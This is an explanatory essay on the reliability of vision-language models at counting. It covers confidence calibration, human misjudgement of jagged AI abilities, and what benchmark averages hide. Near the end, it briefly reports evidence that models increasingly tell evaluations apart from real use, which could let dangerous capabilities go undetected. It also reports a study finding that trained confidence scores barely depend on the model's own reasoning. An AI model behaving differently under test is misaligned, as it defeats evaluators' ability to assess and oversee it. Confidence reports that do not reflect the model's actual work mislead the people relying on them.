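The shopkeeper needs wrong counts to have lower confidence than right ones, and a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 92% of the time and assigns 92% confidence to every count is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shopkeeper choose which counts to check. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

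There are three common ways to get a confidence figure from a model's output. Researchers can look up the probability the model calculated for the number it wrote, ask the model to state its confidence in words, or repeat the question and see how often the answers agree. (El-Shangiti and colleagues' probes, which predict errors from internal activations, are a fourth option for people who can run the model themselves.)

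### The probability of the number

Token probabilities carry some information. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an open Qwen model gave the right number a high probability when a picture had up to four objects, and a lower one when it had five or more. But the researchers included only pictures that the model had counted correctly, so the result shows that confidence falls as pictures get harder but doesn't show whether it is low when the model is wrong.

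*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls a counting anomaly. When the three models tested miscounted, they often gave the wrong number a probability above 90%. For example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92 for a picture of three baseball players. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the best current ones.

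Mann and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question. They report that the models often switched between "Four" and "Three" on such pictures, which would expose the error. They don't say how many errors they caught this way, and the baseball example seems inconsistent with their sampling settings. The model could choose each token only from the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability. If "Four" had 92% by itself, it was the only choice, and a model that answered in one word would have said "Four" all ten times. The answers could have varied if the model wrote other words before the number.

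When a model answers with a bare number, repeating the question mostly gives a rough estimate of the answer's token probability. Repeating it can tell us more when the model reasons first, because each chain of thought may take a different path. But reasoning makes token probability itself less useful, because once a model has written "that makes nine" in its chain of thought, "9" is a very likely final answer whether or not the tally was right.

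### Confidence in words

Companies don't always reveal token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to count things in difficult photographs and give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. The ranges mostly contained it less than 25% of the time, when they should have done so about 95% of the time.

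The models' best guesses were often fairly close, so the main fault was that their ranges were far too narrow. For one photograph, which showed 250 to 280 birds, a person estimating with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would need a range of roughly 190 to 340 to be 95% sure.

There were only 13 questions, so a score under 25% means three or fewer successes. One question, about bamboo trees whose trunks were out of view, had no right answer. The researchers repeated the questions with blurred, noisy and compressed versions of the photographs, making 208 requests per model, but these showed the same 13 scenes. GPT-4V declined to answer 9 times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

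*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested stated confidence much more widely, but did not test counting separately. Most models were overconfident. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, GPT-4.1 was right 43% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.535. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 96%. OpenAI's o3 did much better, with 56% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.111.

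Xuan and colleagues credit o3's ability to work with images while it reasons. The evidence is thin, because only two of their models had this ability, both from OpenAI, and the other, o4-mini, had an error of 0.327 on the same problems.

They also gave models the same mathematical problems as pictures and as text. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the calibration error was 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. The model evidently didn't lower its confidence enough when the picture made the problem harder for it. Its confidence on pictures would badly mislead someone who had learned to trust its confidence on written problems.

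### Training a model to be less sure

Stated confidence can improve with training. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained small Qwen3-VL models to give two scores, one for what they saw (v) and one for their reasoning (r). The overall confidence is

confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean of v and r stays low unless both scores are high. With v = 0.2 and r = 1, it is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

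During training, the model received a reward for right answers and a penalty based on the squared gap between its confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Before weighting, the penalty was 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90% confidence and 0.09 for one at 30%. The researchers had no labels for whether the model had seen the picture correctly, so as a substitute they hid 80% of the picture and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the model's description changed. If they barely changed, the description probably came from the model's expectations rather than the picture. The substitute measure also included how evenly the model spread its probability over possible words.

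Across 13 benchmarks, the average calibration error of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.421 to 0.098. One of the benchmarks, SuperCLEVR, tests counting in computer-generated scenes:

| Counting test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, before training | 92.0% | 0.025 | 0.517 |
| 4B model, after training | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.797 |
| 8B model, before training | 91.0% | 0.332 | 0.545 |
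| 8B model, after training | 94.0% | 0.029 | 0.723 |

The untrained 4B model was well calibrated, with confidence within 2.5 points of its accuracy. But its confidence hardly differed between right and wrong counts, so it didn't help anyone decide which counts to trust. Training made the calibration slightly worse but the confidence far more useful for that decision.

The 8B model's starting error of 0.332 is odd. A model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average, so it would have to be seriously underconfident to have an error that large. Xiao and colleagues also give two values for this model's average starting error, 0.204 in the text and 0.401 in a table. The 4B results are safer to rely on.

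Another test removed the pictures from a set of mathematical problems. Before training, the 4B model's average reported confidence was still 70% without the pictures, compared with 93% with them. After training, it was 22% without the pictures and 83% with them.

#### Does the confidence come from the reasoning?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the model's description of the picture. They replaced the description with a different one and asked the model for its confidence again. The trained 4B model's scores barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the untrained model.

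The researchers then hid more and more of the model's written work. Its confidence fell a little at first, but rose again when all of the work was hidden. About 57% of the trained model's answers contained expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but its confidence didn't consistently drop after them.

The model could have improved its AUROC on counting without checking its own work, by learning which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. For example, it might report low confidence for any picture with 40 objects and high confidence for any picture with five. That would help sort pictures by difficulty, but it wouldn't show when the model had skipped an object in an easy picture, and what the model had learned might not carry over to new kinds of picture.

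Yang and colleagues hid the written work but left the picture visible, so the model could still have based its confidence on the picture. Confidence fell when Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures, which suggests that it depended partly on them. Most of the questions in both studies were mathematical, and all the models were small.

### Asking more than once

Repeating a question exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a model misses 10% of objects on average. If every object has the same 10% chance of going unnoticed each time, all three of three answers will miss a given object only 0.1% of the time. But if the model always misses the same tenth of the objects, such as those half hidden behind others, asking again reveals nothing. Shi and colleagues express this as

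chance that all K answers miss an object = average of (1 − q)^K

where q is the chance that the model reports a particular object, and the average is over all objects.

Tests in which models were asked to click a particular item on a computer screen suggest that many errors repeat when a model answers again. A second answer from GPT-6.1 flagged 17% of its misses. An answer from a different, cheaper model flagged 61%, but it also flagged more answers overall. The tests involved clicking rather than counting, but the models were recent.

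Agreement among a model's answers can't prove that they are right, however many there are. If one photograph shows nine apples and another shows the same nine plus a tenth that the model never notices, the model will give the same answers for both. No rule based on those answers can accept them for the first photograph and reject them for the second. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this argument.

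Errors caused by expectation are especially likely to repeat. A model that answers "four" because dogs have four legs will probably do so every time. Checking its answer against other models may not help, since all five models Vo and colleagues tested usually gave the expected number for the altered animals.

### Which counts should go to a person?

Disagreement between different models is the most promising signal for deciding which counts a person should check. On 600 screen-clicking tasks, Shi and colleagues combined three models' answers into one. The combined answer was wrong 5.8% of the time when the three clicks were close together and 31.7% of the time when they weren't. If counts behave similarly, a person who checked only the counts on which models disagree would be looking where errors are more common, but would miss some errors where the models agree.

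When a model lists the objects and also gives a total, an easier check is to compare the two numbers. If they differ, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference. GPT-6.1 listed 173 shapes but gave a total of 188, so this check would have revealed an error without anyone knowing the true count. The check fails when an object is missing from both the list and the total. On aerial photographs and document pages, Shi and colleagues found that lists and totals differed by averages of 0.1 to 7.4, while the counting errors averaged 5 to 46.

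Stated confidence could help people find the errors of a model like the trained 4B one, but they would still have to check many of its counts. Suppose it counts 1,000 pictures and gets 65 wrong, which matches its accuracy on SuperCLEVR. If the confidence scores for right and wrong counts follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.797, a person would have to check about 400 pictures to find 80% of the errors. With the untrained model's AUROC of 0.517, they would have to check about 780, compared with 800 if they chose pictures at random.

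The shopkeeper would therefore need to test any such signal on photographs of their own stock where the count is already known before relying on it. The newest commercial model in these studies of stated confidence is o3, from 2025, and its good results came from questions that weren't mainly about counting.

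## Why do people misjudge where a model can be trusted?

When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide, users have to judge its reliability from what they have seen it do. They are used to judging other people this way. Someone who can explain a complicated chart can almost certainly count the boxes in a photograph, because nearly everyone who can do the harder task can also do the easier one. A vision-language model's success at a task people find hard is much weaker evidence that it can do one they find easy.

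Suppose a warehouse manager has tested 100 job applicants on a difficult chart and a photograph of stacked boxes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Counted the boxes correctly | Miscounted the boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chart correctly | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| Misread the chart | 41 | 9 | 50 |

Of all the applicants, 90% counted correctly, but among those who read the chart correctly, 98% did. The manager then tries a model that reads 95% of charts correctly but counts the boxes correctly in only 60% of photographs. It reads the test chart correctly, so the manager gives it 1,000 photographs and expects about 20 wrong counts, when there will be about 400.

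The table can also mislead the manager in the other direction. If the manager starts with the photograph and the model miscounts, the manager would infer from the table that the model has only a 10% chance of being able to read the chart, since just one of the ten applicants who miscounted could. The manager would then reject a tool that reads 95% of charts correctly, although both this conclusion and the earlier one would be sensible about another applicant.

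### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two thirds then saw the real scores, and the rest got no feedback.

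Without feedback, people expected the AI to get 3.0 more answers right per set than they did themselves. They expected another person to get only 0.8 more.

People who got feedback learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. Those paired with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though they had been underestimating it at mathematics and video games. People expected more variation from a human partner, although the researchers had matched the human and AI scores topic by topic.

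The researchers chose a language model separately for each topic to match the scores, so the "AI system" may have been more than one model. The comparison is still fair, because participants saw similar scores whether they thought they were judging a person or an AI. But the study doesn't show how well their expectations would fit one real model's strengths and weaknesses.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of questions, spanning 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses.

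People transfer trust only between tasks that seem related, so for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimates at all. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict how people would respond to other pairs.

BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers influence people more than right ones. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to affect it.

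People who generalise in this way can get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user might give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it would get everything right. After seeing the stronger model solve multivariable problems, the same user might give it all kinds of mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

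The evidence that this happens with real models is less clear. Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight language models with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but came last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust the model on questions it gets wrong. This predicted trust was a little over 60% for all eight models, and GPT-4 differed from the best-scoring one by only one or two percentage points. With 500 pairs of questions, a gap that small could be due to chance.

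A smaller test supports the idea that people's rules of thumb work better for judging other people than for judging models. It used 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, and participants didn't know whether a person or a model had given the answers. Their confidence predicted accuracy better when a person had answered than when a model had. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers.

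### Using human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for these errors. They propose that people place ability on a single scale and assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI. The researchers call this human projection and describe it with the formula

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

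where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). If ability is a single scale, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. A silly mistake therefore does more damage to people's trust than a mistake on a hard problem.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests, measuring each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong, both among those people found easy and among those they found hard.

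The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the questions that were easiest for people and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its performance on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had answered one other question correctly, and revised a prediction. For every 10 points harder the question was for humans, a success raised their estimate by about 1.6 percentage points more, and a failure lowered it by about 0.8 points less. The theory predicts the direction of both effects, but the question's difficulty mattered less after a failure than after a success.

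People misjudge an unfamiliar AI when they expect it to struggle with hard questions but its errors follow a different pattern. The expectation is reasonable, and for some models it would be right.

### Trust carried too far

In a field experiment first published as a working paper in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied what happens when professionals use AI for tasks it does well and tasks it does badly. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and others had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

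One assignment asked consultants to develop and market a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

The other assignment was a brand strategy case. To get it right, the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures well but missed an essential clue, and access to it made the consultants less accurate:

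| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompts | 60% |

Harvard Business School attributes the drop to over-reliance, because consultants tended to follow GPT-4's analysis to the wrong conclusion. This shows that experienced people can trust a model on a task it does badly, even when they could do the task better themselves. The reason they trusted it is unclear from this result. Its work on other tasks might have impressed them, or a well-written analysis could have persuaded them by itself.

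GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might find the clue. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concludes that AI abilities remain uneven despite rapid progress, so users still have to recognise which tasks a model does badly.

#### Choosing between a person and an AI

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux tested more directly whether people carry trust from one kind of task to another. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. For each problem, they chose either a person or an AI to answer it and then learned whether the answer was right. The success rates were:

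| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems (grade school) | 78% | 66% |
| Harder problems (high school) | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose whether people or the AI would answer ten more of the easier problems, and made the same choice for ten more of the harder ones. The best choice was people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones, which would give an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything would give 10.1.

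For 59 of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo, and gave answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. In this group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice. Another 58 participants saw the same AI described as a "black box", with no human features. In that group, 15% chose it for both kinds of problem and 73% made the best choice.

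The AI's success rates were the same in both groups, so the difference in over-use must come from how the researchers presented the AI. They think presenting it as human-like encouraged people to expect human-like strengths and weaknesses. Describing it as a black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

The evidence that the black-box description led to better decisions overall is weaker. People in an earlier sample of 309 were also less likely to use the AI for every problem when it was described as a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them hadn't realised which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems by school level for the later sample of 117.

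In the researchers' theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would never settle on using it for only one kind of problem. If the AI did better than people on the hard problems, they would conclude that it must also do better on the easy ones. More than half of the participants in both groups settled on the best division of work, so most of them were not fully projecting human difficulty.

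### Help refused after a silly mistake

In the delegation experiment, refusing the AI altogether would have lost people 4.3 right answers out of 20, compared with 1.2 for using it for everything. In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting, Dreyfuss and Raux studied why people refuse useful help.

The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood a question and given a useless answer. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. The researchers give the example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while one about the best brand of baby food would be just as useless and much harder to understand.

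Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, but the strange mistakes reduced participants' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and one to parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after the understandable mistakes and 39% after the strange ones.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the gap between them can't reflect a difference in its quality. Parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. The effect on actual use is less certain, because only 3.3% of one group and 1.3% of the other went on to use Dewey, or about 15 people and 6.

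#### An experiment that found little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find a similar effect with an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to more complex ones. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

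Participants then had a chance to earn 50 cents whenever the tool drew a diagram correctly, and stated how much they would pay to use it. It made sense to offer more if they trusted the tool more. Average offers fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference to how much people offered. They offered an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. Before rounding, the researchers estimated the difference at about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent. There could still be a small effect, perhaps as large as the 3-cent drop between one error and three. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a main test.

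Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear. Participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, or in reverse order, so they could easily notice that the tool failed only at one end. Dewey's strange answers followed no obvious pattern, which might explain why they had a larger effect. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, so this explanation is a guess. A better test would use the same errors and change only how easy the pattern is to see.

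### Does experience correct the mistake?

People learn from feedback, but not completely. In the trivia experiment, their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. After 16 sets, people still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than an equally high-scoring person.

Participants' estimates for each topic also stayed too close to the AI's overall average. Some of this caution was sensible, because by the last round they had seen the AI's results on only 36 questions per topic. For an AI that gets about half of them right, a score based on 36 questions is typically off by about one point out of 12. But people had equally limited evidence about human partners and were still more willing to believe that those partners had distinct strengths.

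In the delegation experiment, 45% of the people who worked with "Morgan" still didn't make the best choice after 60 problems. They saw results only for whichever answerer they picked, so someone who stopped giving the AI easy problems also stopped learning how well it did on them. A user who gives up on a model after one bad count may likewise never find out that it reads charts well.

General experience with AI may not help much either. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, saving and sharing money. The average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and the study found no evidence that people with more AI experience predicted better. This is indirect evidence about learning, because the study compared different people instead of following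 the same people as they gained experience. The questions also had no right answers, unlike counting tasks.

Learning where a model can be trusted is probably harder in ordinary use than in most of these experiments, where participants found out straight away whether an answer was right. Someone who asks a model to count boxes usually doesn't know the true number, and 46 looks as plausible as 48. Errors can also be too rare to notice in a short trial. The best model on Roboflow's photographs was right 92.8% of the time, and a user who tested a model with that accuracy on ten photographs would have a 47% chance of seeing no errors. Ten correct counts of everyday objects would also be very weak evidence that the model can handle images of tangled ropes or five-legged dogs.

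### Do the findings apply to images?

None of these experiments tested whether people trust a model to count after seeing it read a chart correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux left out math problems that needed pictures or charts, because ChatGPT couldn't process images when they collected their data. Vafa and colleagues also used only text, and Kelly and colleagues say image classification still needs testing.

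The most relevant evidence on images comes from rail safety. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed 33 people sequences of ten images of people on or near railway tracks. Red highlights showed which people an AI had supposedly detected. In fact, Müller had placed the highlights by hand, which made it possible to control the errors exactly. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100:

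| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see or identify | 66.2 |
| Missed people in plain sight | 53.9 |

When the AI missed people in plain sight, the ratings fell 12 points more than when its misses were plausible. This fits the finding that silly mistakes do extra damage. But the drop from perfect detection to plausible misses was more than twice as large, so missing anyone at all mattered more than how obvious the miss was.

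Part of the 12-point difference may also come from how much danger the missed person was in. Participants knew that the AI's only job was to detect people, not to judge risk, but they still gave much lower ratings when it missed someone on the tracks. The people it missed in plain sight were also generally closer to the train. When the missed person was on the tracks less than 40 metres away, the pattern reversed, and ratings averaged 44.9 for implausible misses and 36.3 for plausible ones. Two further experiments also found low ratings for plausible misses, but neither included implausible ones.

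A few bad images also strongly influenced the overall judgement. After implausible misses, participants rated the whole sequence 53.9 on average, although their ratings of its individual images averaged 69.0. If people judge counting similarly, one glaring miscount could outweigh many correct counts.

The experiment measured ratings, and people who rate a system poorly may still use it. Müller also cites earlier research in which people underestimated the reliability of object detectors that had failed on easy-looking images. But in other studies Müller cites, people could often predict which images an AI would misclassify, so people don't always misjudge what a model can see.

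That judgement helps with some counting comparisons but not others. Crowded and overlapping shapes slow people down and also lead models to make more errors, so a user who expects more mistakes in a crowded photograph will usually be right. But the same user would go wrong in comparing a chessboard with a five-legged dog, because a person would find the dog's legs much easier to count, while GPT-5 was far better at counting the chess pieces.

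Users are also more likely to notice some errors than others. Anyone who looks at the five-legged dog can see that "four" is wrong, and may then refuse the model's help with charts. But a user would have to count a whole stack of 48 boxes to find out that the model had missed two, and so may go on trusting the model.

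## What do overall scores hide from evaluators?

An evaluator can test a model on thousands of questions, far more than a new user will have seen it answer. But evaluators often reduce the results to one average, and a model with a higher average can be worse at counting. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResVision*, tested four models on 29 benchmarks, without tools and at the highest reasoning effort. These are some of the results for two of them:

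| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 29 benchmarks | 75.7% | 72.0% |
| MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | 86.4% | 84.5% |
| CountQA (counting in crowded photographs) | 69.9% | 77.3% |
| VLMsAreBiased (altered animals, logos and flags) | 46.2% | 62.2% |

Someone who chose Kimi K3 for a counting job because of its higher average would have chosen the worse counter. Each benchmark has equal weight, so a 29-point drop in a model's CountQA score would lower the average by only one point.

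### An average over uneven ground

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in their experiment with consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it for uneven performance across tasks. By February 2026 the word had reached policymakers. The government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI capabilities as jagged and notes that leading systems struggle with some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in an image.

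Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a mathematical model of the problem. Imagine every possible task laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points on the line, the AI knows the right answer. Between two such points, a and b, it has to work out an answer from its neighbours, and its expected squared error on task x is

error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

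The error is zero at the ends of the gap, a and b, and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length. So the AI does worse on average in a long gap than in a short one, and a long gap also contains more tasks.

Gans illustrates the consequence with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span under their feet is

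0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points lie at random along the line, the gap containing a user's task is on average twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice as large.

The same arithmetic applies to test scores. In an invented example, an evaluator sorts users' pictures into ten kinds. Nine kinds each make up 5% of the pictures, and the model gets 2% of those wrong. The tenth kind, crowded shelves, makes up the other 55%, and the model gets 40% of those wrong.

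average by kind of picture = (9 × 2% + 40%) / 10 = 5.8%

average by use = (9 × 2% + 11 × 40%) / 20 = 22.9%

An evaluator who weights each kind of picture equally would report an error rate of 5.8%, while users would get a wrong answer for more than 20% of pictures.

The difference can also go the other way. If the model got 2% of the crowded shelves wrong and 40% of everything else, the average by kind would be 36.2% and the average by use 19.1%. Gans's model rules this out by assuming that users' tasks fall evenly along the line, so that the largest regions are always the weakest. But companies may train their models most on the tasks users bring most often. Gans's model is therefore a good reason to weight test results by use, but it doesn't show that published scores usually make models look better than they are. A benchmark made from a random sample of users' own questions wouldn't have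 this problem.

Gans also uses the bridge to explain why better models can remain uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Average error would halve, but the weak regions would be as prominent as before.

In the model, users can't see where the gaps are. Someone who can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres should refuse the original bridge, because the average they would experience is 6.8 metres. If they could see the pylons, they could use the 2-metre spans and avoid the others. Knowing where an AI is reliable can therefore make it worth using even when its average reliability is too low.

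Real models can have very sharp edges between strong and weak regions. Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Flash-Next strips that were ten visual tokens wide and contained between 6 and 20 objects. It counted at least 93% of the strips correctly when there were 6 or 8 objects, 27% when there were 10, and none when there were 12 or more. Over the seven numbers tested, its average was about 31%, which would be a poor guide to a strip with 8 objects or one with 15. (There were only 15 test strips for each number, but the drop is far too large to be chance.)

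### Tests on which children did better

Two benchmarks from January 2026 set out to measure visual skills that people acquire in childhood. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and collected 388 questions on such things as following a line through a tangle, matching shapes and counting. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, although it had scored 92.8% on MMMU. Three of the 22 kinds of question involve counting:

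| What to count | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 24.1% |
| Copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% | 25.7% | 6.7% |
| Blocks in a three-dimensional stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| **All 388 questions** | **94.1%** | **49.7%** | **34.4%** | **14.2%** |

The blocks are hard because some are hidden behind or beneath others, so counting the visible ones isn't enough.

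Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

The comparison with adults is much stronger than the one with children. On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points is only four questions, and all the children came from a single school population. Chen and colleagues' claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly contradicts their own results. A model that got about half of the full benchmark wrong did better than the three-year-olds on the short version.

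*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on ten tasks, each with 50 multiple-choice questions. One task was to count body parts in pictures such as a hand with extra fingers, and another was to count objects in a cluttered scene. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best average, 67.3, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. The children's results show that the questions are manageable at that age, but three children are too few to show how well six-year-olds in general would do. GPT-5's average also hides a wide range, from 48 for following paths and sequences to 82 for visual memory.

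Reading a clock face is a similar case. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, the best model on a test called ClockBench read 50.6% of analogue clocks correctly, while people read about 90%.

#### How far the gap has closed

By July 2026, the best BabyVision scores were close to those of adults. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reported 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. These models could run Python code, for example to crop or measure the picture, whereas the models Chen and colleagues tested reasoned from the picture without running code.

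That difference accounts for much of the improvement, at least for Kimi K3. Zhan and colleagues ran BabyVision in three ways. In the first, the model received the original picture. In the second, software first resized each picture according to how much fine detail it contained, and the model had no tools. In the third, the model could also zoom in, and each close-up came with a copy of the whole picture to show where the detail belonged.

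| BabyVision score | Original picture | Resized picture | Resized, with zooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34% | 48% | 59% |

Enlarging the pictures raised every model's score by at least 14 points, even though it added no information. So a low score on the original pictures doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, because it may succeed when the details are large enough.

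The gains didn't extend to counting in photographs. Resizing changed the CountQA scores by less than two points in either direction. With both resizing and zooming, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gained 31 points on BabyVision and 27 on the altered pictures, but lost 4 on CountQA. An evaluator would learn very little about any of these changes from the model's average over the 29 benchmarks, which rose by 5 points.

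### Two mistaken inferences

A model with a high overall score may still count unreliably. Kimi K3 got 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in Moonshot AI's tests. On everyday photographs, it counted correctly only 46.0% of the time, according to Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026). Part of this gap may come from differences in reasoning effort. Moonshot AI used the highest setting, while Roboflow probably used a low one, since its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same comparison matches that model's low-effort result. But Gemini scored 71.6% on those photographs, so low effort can't fully explain Kimi K3's result.

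The opposite mistake is to conclude from an elementary error that a model must be weak at harder tasks. This can be more serious, because some of those tasks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list counting among the weaknesses of leading systems. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A model's failure to count a dog's legs is no evidence against that possibility. Answering biology questions draws mainly on written knowledge, and tests with altered pictures suggest that a model can know a lot about dogs and still misreport the one it is shown.

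#### Why inability is hard to show

A model that fails a test may still succeed under other conditions, whereas a single success proves that it can do the task at least once. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts evaluators choose, so it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a particular dangerous task. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

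Repeated failures also can't show that a model never succeeds. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even this limit applies only to attempts made with the same kind of prompt, tools and reasoning effort.

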